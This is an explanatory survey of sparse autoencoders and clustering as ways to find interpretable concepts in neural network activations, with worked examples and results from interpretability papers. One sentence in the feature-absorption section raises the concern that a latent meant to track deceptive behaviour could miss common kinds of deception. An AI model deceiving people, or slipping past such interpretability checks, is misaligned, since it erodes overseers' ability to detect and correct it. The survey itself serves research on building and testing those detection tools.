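# Sparse autoencoders and clustering as ways to discover concepts in neural network activations

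## Activations, concepts and discovery without labels

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Training, rather than the network's designers, determines what these numbers represent. Two families of methods search the lists for concepts that a person could recognise, such as "French text" or "animal ears", without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Clustering groups lists that are close together and describes each list by its group. The two methods make different assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, so they may well find different concepts in the same numbers.

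### One token, one image patch

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) examines Pythia-70M, a small open model in which the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers. In the larger Pythia-410M, it has 1,024. The activation for "bank" after "river" differs from the activation for "bank" after "savings" because the layers mix in information from earlier words.

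Vision models work similarly, with patches in place of tokens. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, applies the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches, so one photograph yields hundreds of activations, such as one for the patch over a dog's ear and another for the grass behind it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes each activation as a vector of perhaps 512 numbers.

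In many layers, each number in the activations is the output of one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and they found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of them.

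Superposition cannot be the whole explanation for neurons that respond to mixtures of concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still did so. They explain this with an example in which four concepts, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts correctly for A and splits its probability equally among the other three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both concepts.

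### Concepts, directions, regions and dictionaries

A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and distinguishes it from a feature, which is one of the numbers that represent the input. Many other papers use "feature" for both, which obscures the fact that a number can vary without tracking anything a person could name. In an SAE, the unit that produces such a number is called a latent.

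If activations are points in a space with 512 axes, a direction is an arrow in that space. To find how far an activation extends along it, one multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. For example, the activation (3, 4) extends 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single neuron is the special case where the arrow lies along one axis. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. On this view, a concept can be present to different degrees, and one activation can extend along many concept directions at once.

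A region is a part of activation space, such as all the points closer to one chosen point than to any other chosen point. An activation is either inside a region or outside it. A region matches a concept if the inputs whose activations fall inside it share a property that other inputs lack.

A dictionary is the full set of elements that a method has available for describing activations. For an SAE the elements are directions, and the description of an activation x is a weighted sum:

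x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the decoder direction of one latent, and each f is that latent's strength on this input. Nearly all of these strengths are zero. For clustering, the elements are representatives of the groups, and the description of an activation is the nearest representative. In k-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, each representative is a centroid, the mean of the activations in its group.

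### Presence, isolation and use

Saying that a method "found the concept of French in the network" could mean that the activations contain information about French, that the method has separated this information from everything else, or that the network relies on it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

A concept is present if one can work it out from the activation. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the concept. High accuracy can mislead, because a probe may memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, a control task in which each word type gets a random label. If a probe does about as well on the random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

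A method isolates a concept if one element of its dictionary responds to that concept and to little else. A concept can be present in the activations without being isolated. For example, 512 numbers can together determine whether a text is French even though no single number tracks French. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined isolation using sentiment, domain, voice and tense. The features they studied typically responded to only one concept each, but each concept was spread over many features, and increasing or decreasing a single feature often changed several concepts in the model. The texts that activate a feature can therefore suggest that it is specific to one concept even when it is a poor way to control that concept.

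A network uses a concept if its output depends on information about that concept, and only an intervention can establish this. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for such dependence by removing the information from the activations, running the rest of the network, and checking whether its behaviour changed. Properties that probes predicted well often mattered little for the network's own task.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It took a probe that separates true from false statements and broke it down into SAE latents, then ranked the latents by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only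 for alignment with the probe and 1% for random latents.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' activations, yet swapping in activations from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

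Information can be present in a network's activations without the network using it, and this also influenced the design of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues knew of stronger algorithms for finding sparse descriptions, but worried that these might recover information the network itself can't read. They saw SAEs as a partial safeguard because an SAE is about as simple as one of the network's own layers. The argument is sensible, but showing that the network uses a feature still requires an intervention.

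### What "without labels" means

A method is unsupervised if it builds its dictionary without labels. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and a clustering algorithm groups them. Neither is given labels marking which tokens are French. Peng and colleagues describe a concept as an input to a probe, because someone must specify it before training, and as an output of an SAE, because the researcher may not have known beforehand that it was worth asking about.

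Researchers can add labels after discovery, to name the latents. A latent is at first identified only by its index, so someone has to read the texts that activate it and describe what they share. Because dictionaries contain thousands or millions of latents, researchers usually use a language model for this. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, the model writes a description from sample texts, then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will respond to other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, but "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which shows that a plausible description can have no predictive value.

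Researchers can also use labels to search a finished dictionary, for example by choosing as the "French" element the one that best matches a labelled set of examples. This makes the choice of element supervised, even though the dictionary was learned without labels. With a million candidates, some element will match a small labelled set by chance, so a fair test requires choosing the element on one set of examples and scoring it on another.

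Unsupervised methods still depend on human choices, such as the layer, the size of the dictionary and the data. Carter and colleagues point out that their atlas can only show activations that occur in their sample, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They noticed that the people in their visualisations had a uniform skin colour and suspected that the training data was the cause.

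### From Elman to the Activation Atlas

Clustering of activations goes back at least to 1988. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) applied it to a network that had learned a small artificial grammar. A better-known example is *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). Elman trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in with each new word, to predict the next word in 10,000 two- and three-word sentences built from a vocabulary of 29 words. He encoded each word as a string of bits with a different single bit switched on, so the input contained no information about what "cat" and "mouse" have in common.

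After training, Elman ran the sentences through the network once more and saved the 150 hidden-unit activations for each word in context as a vector, about 27,000 in all. He averaged the vectors for each word and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages. This method joins the closest items first, then joins the resulting groups into a tree. The tree split into verbs and nouns. The verbs were grouped by whether they take a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns split further into humans, large animals and small animals. Elman concluded that nearby representations form classes and that broader categories occupy larger regions of the space, with soft boundaries between some of them.

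Tony Plate warned Elman, in a personal communication cited in a footnote to the same paper, that the averaging might produce the tree by itself. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category follow similar words, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman agreed that one should check for this by clustering the activations for individual occurrences.

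Elman's follow-up experiment does not resolve Plate's concern about the influence of surrounding words. With no further training, Elman put an invented word, "zog", wherever "man" could occur, and it took the place of "man" in the tree. Because the network had never trained on "zog", the surrounding words must have determined its position. The network's predictions did come close to the true probabilities of the next word, which suggests that it had learned something about word classes, but Elman never altered the activations to test whether these groupings carried that knowledge.

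In the Activation Atlas, Carter and colleagues applied a related idea to a million images. They kept the activation of one random patch from each image and used an algorithm called UMAP to place the million vectors on a plane, with similar ones near each other. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture to represent each average. The resulting map had areas for animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

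An atlas bins activations on a flattened map, which is not strictly clustering. The team also tried clustering methods, including k-means and the density-based method DBSCAN, but judged the pictures of the resulting centroids worse and harder to interpret. This was a subjective judgment about one network, and they left the question open. They were more confident that an atlas shows the combinations that occur but loses the individual parts that make them up.

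The atlas led to a test of whether the network used the features it displayed. One cell seemed to cover both the red stitching of a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark, and pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top classification to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, caused the intended error about 40% of the time.

### From sparse coding to language models

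Sparse autoencoders grew out of research on images and the brain. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, assumed that any small patch of a natural image is a sum of a few basic patterns from a larger set. Their algorithm looked for the set that minimised the sum of the squared error of the rebuilt patch and a penalty for using many patterns at once. On artificial images with known components, it recovered those components, even when they overlapped. It also learned 192 patterns from 16 × 16-pixel patches of ten landscape photographs. Although nothing in the algorithm specified edges, most of these patterns were short oriented edges and stripes, similar to those that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals.

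In a longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field focused on the overcomplete case, where the dictionary has more elements than the data has dimensions. Many different sums can then reconstruct the same patch, and the penalty determines which one is used. Language-model SAEs inherited this setting. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs as built directly on decades of sparse coding.

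Researchers later applied sparse dictionary learning to a network's own activations instead of pixels. Cunningham and colleagues name two forerunners: Yun and colleagues, who applied the method to a language model in 2021, and Sharkey and colleagues, whose SAE work Cunningham's team extended. Cunningham's team published their paper in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs in October. Bricken's team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

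### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of dictionary elements that describe one activation | Latent strengths of 0, 2.1, 0, 0 and 0.4 give an L0 of 2 |
| Explained variance | 1 minus the total squared reconstruction error, divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean | An error of 50 against a spread of 200 gives 75% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (the share of an element's active inputs that have the concept) and recall (the share of inputs with the concept on which it is active) | Precision of 0.8 and recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.62 |
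| AUROC | Chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it, with ties counting half | Scores of 3 and 1 with the concept, 2 and 0 without, give 3 of 4 pairs in order: 0.75 |

L0 and explained variance need no labels. They should be interpreted together, because a method that can use more elements for each activation can usually reconstruct it better. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. K-means always has an L0 of 1, so its explained variance is hard to compare directly with theirs.

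F1 and AUROC need labelled inputs. They give evidence about isolation when applied to a single element and about presence when applied to a probe on the whole activation, but they don't show whether the network uses the concept. The two scores can also disagree when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tokens are French, and a latent that is either on or off is on for 90 of the French tokens and 5% of the others, which is 4,995 tokens. Its AUROC is about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its F1 is only about 0.03, because fewer than one in fifty of the tokens that activate it are French.

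## How a sparse autoencoder recovers concepts, and what superposition assumes

An SAE can recover concepts only if the network stores them in a form that weighted sums can describe. The standard model treats each activation x as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + noise

Each v is the direction of one concept. Each a is the strength of that concept in the input, which is zero when the concept is absent and positive when it is present. Researchers observe only the activation x. From many activations, the SAE has to learn decoder directions that match the unknown v and estimate the strengths for every input.

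### Four premises

The model rests on four premises, and each needs its own evidence. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept has its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. Other arrangements are possible but take several layers to read, and Elhage and colleagues expect them to be inefficient. The premise is therefore a reasonable guess about networks in general, but it could be wrong for particular concepts.

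The second premise is that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. A French contract and a French recipe share the same "French" vector, and the contract's activation is that vector plus the one for "legal text". If a network represented French contracts with a vector unrelated to those two, an SAE would need a separate latent for them.

The third assumption is that only a few concepts are active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King. This argument is convincing for specific concepts, but less so for general ones such as "is a noun", which apply to a large share of tokens.

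Superposition gets its name from the last premise, that there may be more concepts than dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that can function with slight overlaps could therefore store far more than 512 concepts in 512 numbers. This introduces the ambiguity of any overcomplete dictionary, which the assumption that few concepts are active has to resolve.

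### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three concepts in two dimensions, represented by arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two different arrows, which measures how far one extends along the other, is −0.5. We can estimate how strongly each concept contributes to an activation by taking the activation's dot product with each arrow and replacing negative results with zero.

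| Concepts present at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products with v₁, v₂, v₃ | After zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept comes back exactly, because its overlaps with the other two arrows are negative and setting negative readings to zero removes them. Two concepts of equal strength each come back at half strength, because each one's negative overlap subtracts from the other's reading. Doubling every reading would correct this case, but a single concept of strength 1 would then come back as 2. If the strengths are unequal, the weaker concept can be lost. For example, strengths of 1 and 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and −0.1, and the −0.1 is then set to zero.

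When two concepts are present, the activation still contains enough information to recover their strengths. The only sum of at most two arrows with non-negative strengths that gives (0.5, 0.87) is v₁ + v₂, so an algorithm that searched for the sparsest sum would recover both strengths exactly, which the simple dot products fail to do. When all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and no algorithm can distinguish the result from an input with no concepts.

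The example also shows how sparse concepts must be for superposition to help. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The squared error, summed over the three strengths, is 0 when at most one concept is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. The average error is therefore 1.5p²(1 + p). Alternatively, the network could drop one concept and give the other two perpendicular directions, so that they don't interfere with each other. The best constant guess for the dropped concept is its average strength, p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). The overlapping arrangement has the lower error when p is below 1/3. Its error is about 65 times smaller than the alternative's at p = 0.01 and more than twice as large at p = 0.5.

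Elhage and colleagues found a similar trade-off in small trained networks. Each network compresses a list of concept strengths into fewer numbers, then rebuilds the list and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks had two dimensions in which to store five concepts of differing importance. When the concepts were usually present, the trained network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

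Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more concepts than they had dimensions. The ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless as long as only one concept is active, which is why the triangle works so well. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon overlap positively, by 0.31, so the network also needs a negative offset to suppress false readings. The networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and the team considered it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks.

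The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had 1,000 concepts of varying frequency. They represented frequent concepts better than rare ones and stored most concepts either almost fully or hardly at all. If real networks behave similarly, some rare concepts are missing from the activations, so no method could find them there.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder estimates the strength of each latent, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

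fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, cᵢ is its offset and x̂ is the reconstruction. The readout in the three-arrow example is this encoder with wᵢ = vᵢ and all offsets at zero. An SAE learns its encoder and decoder directions separately, so the direction that activates a latent can differ from the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction.

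Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss averaged over many activations. Templeton and colleagues used

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of each decoder direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

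Training uses an L1 penalty rather than a penalty on the number of active latents because it proceeds by small adjustments. These usually leave the number unchanged, so it can't be used to work out which adjustments help. The L1 penalty falls steadily as a strength shrinks towards zero, but it also shrinks the strengths of concepts that are present. For a single latent with strength f, a decoder direction of length 1 and a concept of true strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE assigns a strength of 0.9 to a concept of strength 1 and misses any concept weaker than 0.1.

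TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder results for each activation and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets results below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Suppose the encoder computes 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 for four latents. A plain ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with k = 2 keeps 0.9 and 0.5, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.6 keeps only 0.9.

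TopK uses the same number of latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. BatchTopK selects the largest latent values across a batch of activations, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU also allows the number to vary.

### Training an SAE and reading its latents

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and rescaled them so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Their λ of 5 is meaningful only at that scale. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents in a single pass over the data. The compute needed for training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so they first ran smaller experiments to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between latents and steps.

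Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest had roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Dead latents are hard to revive with a ReLU, because a latent that is always at zero receives no training signal from the reconstruction error. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore be much larger than the number of concepts it could describe.

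After training, researchers run a large body of text through the network and the SAE, then read the texts that activate a given latent most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each latent. One latent's examples mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and another's concern transport infrastructure such as bridges, tunnels and railway lines. The team had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each latent's description fitted texts that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They chose these latents because their interpretations were straightforward, so the ratings don't show how well descriptions would fit the average latent.

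Because this procedure starts from texts on which the latent is active, it can show that the concept is usually present in those texts but cannot find texts that contain the concept while the latent is inactive. For example, twenty activating texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge give no evidence about how many other mentions the latent did not activate on.

### Why low reconstruction error does not identify the right dictionary

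Even if an SAE reconstructs activations almost perfectly, its decoder directions may differ from the concept directions in the network. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, call this problem non-identifiability. They define a concept as one output of a function that maps an activation back to the hidden factors that produced the input, such as pose or lighting in a photograph. Many such functions can fit about equally well, and nobody can determine which is correct without knowing the hidden factors or the process that turned them into data. They take this result from earlier mathematical work.

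Reconstruction accuracy alone does not determine the decoder directions. A sparse autoencoder approximates a matrix of activations A as ZD, where Z contains the strengths and D contains the decoder directions. For any invertible matrix M, (ZM)(M⁻¹D) = ZD, so the strengths ZM and directions M⁻¹D reconstruct the activations exactly as well as Z and D. Requiring the strengths to be non-negative and mostly zero rules out most of these alternatives, which is the mathematical reason for wanting sparsity.

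Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose "French" is the direction (1, 0), "legal text" is (0, 1), and a French contract has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs everything, and so does one that adds a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), for French legal text. The larger dictionary represents the contract with one latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty is 1.41λ instead of 2λ. It is sparser by both measures, although the data contain only two concepts and its "French" latent does not activate on French contracts.

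"French legal text" is a good concept, and a network might well have a separate direction for it. But the reconstructions are identical whether or not the network has that direction, so we cannot use the SAE's loss to tell whether it does. In practice, as Rocchi and colleagues note, small changes to an SAE's settings can produce very different dictionaries with similar error.

### A test with known directions

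The true concept directions in a real network are unknown, so researchers test recovery on artificial activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built theirs from the superposition model. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions, with weights that varied moderately around 1, and each direction was active or inactive independently of the others.

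The team trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these activations. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the correct values for both settings, which researchers normally have to guess. To score recovery, the team found the decoder direction closest to each true direction and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

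In the first version of the test, all directions were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the second version, some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find with latents in real SAEs. The most common appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

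The skewed frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss so many directions and still reconstruct fairly well. Finding exactly the most common 8% of directions would cover about 55% of all occurrences in the data, and finding the most common 43% would cover nearly 99%. Yet explained variance was about the same for TopK as for the SAEs that recovered far fewer directions, so a researcher could not have used it to decide which dictionary to trust.

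Crowding causes part of the difficulty. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, and with 20 active at once, the overlaps add up to a typical error of about 0.45 in each dot product. Judged by dot products alone, about 40 of the 3,180 absent directions would appear stronger than a direction present at strength 1. The same team's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, were less crowded. They used 80 to 320 latents for each activation of 2,304 numbers, or at most one active latent for every seven dimensions, compared with one for every five in the artificial data.

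Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK solved the equal-frequency version almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions, but they did not test this separately. They also expect real activations to be harder, because concepts in real text occur together instead of independently. The safest result to generalize is that SAEs with about the same explained variance can differ roughly fivefold in how many true directions they recover. The team also found that, on real activations, SAEs with partly random, frozen weights scored close to fully trained ones on common benchmarks.

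### Feature absorption

Concepts that occur together cause a more specific error, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when one concept implies another. For example, whenever the word "short" occurs, a word that starts with S occurs too.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever else is specific to "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is then s + t. An SAE with one latent for s and one for t activates both for this word, with an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the t latent's decoder direction changes to s + t and the s latent stays off, the reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

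A single latent can implement this exception, whereas the French contract requires an extra one. If the encoder direction of the "starts with S" latent is s − t, its dot product with s is 1 and its dot product with s + t is 0. The latent is therefore on for other words that start with S and off for "short". The change doesn't affect the latent's response to other inputs, since t never occurs without s.

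Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four concepts, four latents and 50 dimensions. The concept directions were perpendicular, so there was no superposition. The first concept was present in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The team then made the second concept occur only when the first did, without changing how often it occurred. The first latent no longer activated when the second concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the activations containing the first concept. The second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both concepts. The SAE still recovered the two independent concepts.

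They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published. They prompted the model with words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. In one early-layer SAE, a latent appeared to track words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on other S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could recover its first letter from the activation. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

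The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of that of the main S latent. But it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the team deleted the latent, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they deleted any other. The large effect disappeared when they repeated the deletion after removing the latent's component along the probe direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had encoded in the "short" latent.

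To measure how common this is, the team collected words whose first letter the probe identified correctly while all the main latents for that letter were silent. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe direction. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent is only weakened. The method also works only up to layer 17 of 26, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

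Absorption occurred in every SAE they examined, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other small models. Larger and sparser SAEs had more absorption. No SAE's first-letter latents matched the probes' F1 scores. Latents in very sparse SAEs tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while those in denser SAEs caught more cases but raised more false alarms. Changing the size or sparsity changed which errors occurred but did not eliminate them.

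Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one general latent into several narrower ones. For example, one of the Gemma SAEs has one latent that responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responds to words starting with a capital "L". Someone who finds both can combine them to recover the general concept. With absorption, the cases the general latent misses are scattered across latents for individual words, and the strongest examples for those latents don't show that they also carry first-letter information.

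An accurate description of the S latent is therefore something like "starts with S, unless a more specific latent covers the word". The inputs that activate it most strongly would look the same with or without these exceptions, so finding the exceptions requires labelled inputs on which the latent should be active. Interventions also become harder to interpret, because deleting the S latent leaves the information about the first letter of "short" intact, while deleting the "short" latent removes spelling information along with the word's meaning.

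First letters are a convenient test because the correct answer is known for every word. Nobody has shown that absorption is equally common for more abstract concepts, but the mechanism requires only that one concept imply another, which is true of many concepts people care about. Chanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about latents for bias or deceptive behaviour. A latent that seems to track deception in general could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own latents.

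## How clustering recovers concepts, and what proximity assumes

Clustering groups activations that lie close together and treats whatever the members of a group have in common as a candidate concept. Unlike an SAE, it doesn't assume that a network adds concepts together.

### Closeness and meaning

Clustering assumes that activations sharing a concept lie close together. There is some reason to expect this, because a network's later layers usually turn small differences in an activation into small differences in the output. But a network can also predict the same word from two activations that are far apart, so one concept could occupy several separate regions, and clustering would return each region as a different concept.

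Clustering also assumes that distance reflects meaning. Distance combines every difference between two activations into one number, and concepts that move the activation further have more effect on that number. Suppose each activation is the sum of a word vector of length 3 and a context vector of length 1, and all the word and context vectors are perpendicular to one another. The same word in two contexts gives activations 1.4 apart, while two words in the same context give activations 4.2 apart. Clustering will group these activations by word first, even if the researcher cares only about context.

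Most clustering methods also put each activation in exactly one group. A French contract has to go with French text, with legal text or into a separate group for French legal text. Soft clustering instead gives each activation a share in every group. Because the shares add up to 1, they can represent uncertainty between "French" and "legal text" but can't show that both are fully present. Hierarchical clustering lets an activation belong to nested groups, such as "rock bands" and "American rock bands". This works when one concept contains the other, which isn't true of French and legal text. Both variants still assume that activations close together have similar meanings.

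### K-means on six points

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for k centroids that minimise

error = ‖x₁ − c(x₁)‖² + ‖x₂ − c(x₂)‖² + ‖x₃ − c(x₃)‖² + …

where c(x) is the centroid nearest to the activation x. Lloyd's algorithm reduces this error by alternating two steps. It assigns each point to its nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of its points. Neither step can increase the error, because the mean is the position with the smallest total squared distance to a group.

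The table shows two rounds with k = 2 and starting centroids at points A and C. Its entries are squared distances.

| Point | Round 1: to (1, 1) | Round 1: to (4, 2) | Round 2: to (1, 2) | Round 2: to (7, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 52 |
| B (1, 3) | 4 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| C (4, 2) | 10 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| D (8, 4) | 58 | 20 | 53 | 2 |
| E (7, 7) | 72 | 34 | 61 | 4 |
| F (9, 7) | 100 | 50 | 89 | 8 |

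In round 1, A and B go to the first centroid and the other four points go to the second, giving an error of 108. Moving the centroids to the group means, (1, 2) and (7, 5), reduces the error to 34. In round 2, C is now closer to the first centroid, so it changes groups and the error falls to 25. The centroids then move to (2, 2) and (8, 6), which reduces the error to 16. A third round changes nothing. The total squared distance of the points from their overall mean is 94, so the two centroids explain 83% of the variance.

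A soft version would instead split C between the two groups in round 2. If both groups are round Gaussian clouds of equal weight, with a variance of 9 along each axis, C belongs 62% to the first group and 38% to the second.

Lloyd's algorithm can also stop at a poor clustering. For example, the points might be the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2), with starting centroids at (2.5, 0) and (2.5, 2). Each centroid is already the mean of its two nearest points, so the algorithm stops at once with an error of 25. Pairing the corners along the short sides would give an error of 4.

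*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) says that k-means assumes groups are nearly spherical and have similar numbers of members. The boundary between two k-means groups always lies halfway between their centroids, so members of a broad group can be assigned to a tight group nearby. For example, suppose a broad group covers positions −6 to 6 on a line, with a mean of 0, and a tight group covers 7.5 to 8.5, with a mean of 8. The midpoint between the means is 4, so members of the broad group between 4 and 6 are closer to the tight group's centroid.

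Unequal cluster sizes matter because a few words are very common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) tested the effect on the task of discovering words in unlabeled speech. K-means tended to produce clusters of similar size, and methods that build clusters by merging smaller ones recovered the distinct words better in all three languages. Language-model activations differ from speech segments, but concepts in text also vary enormously in frequency, so k-means probably has the same bias there.

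### Image segments in ACE

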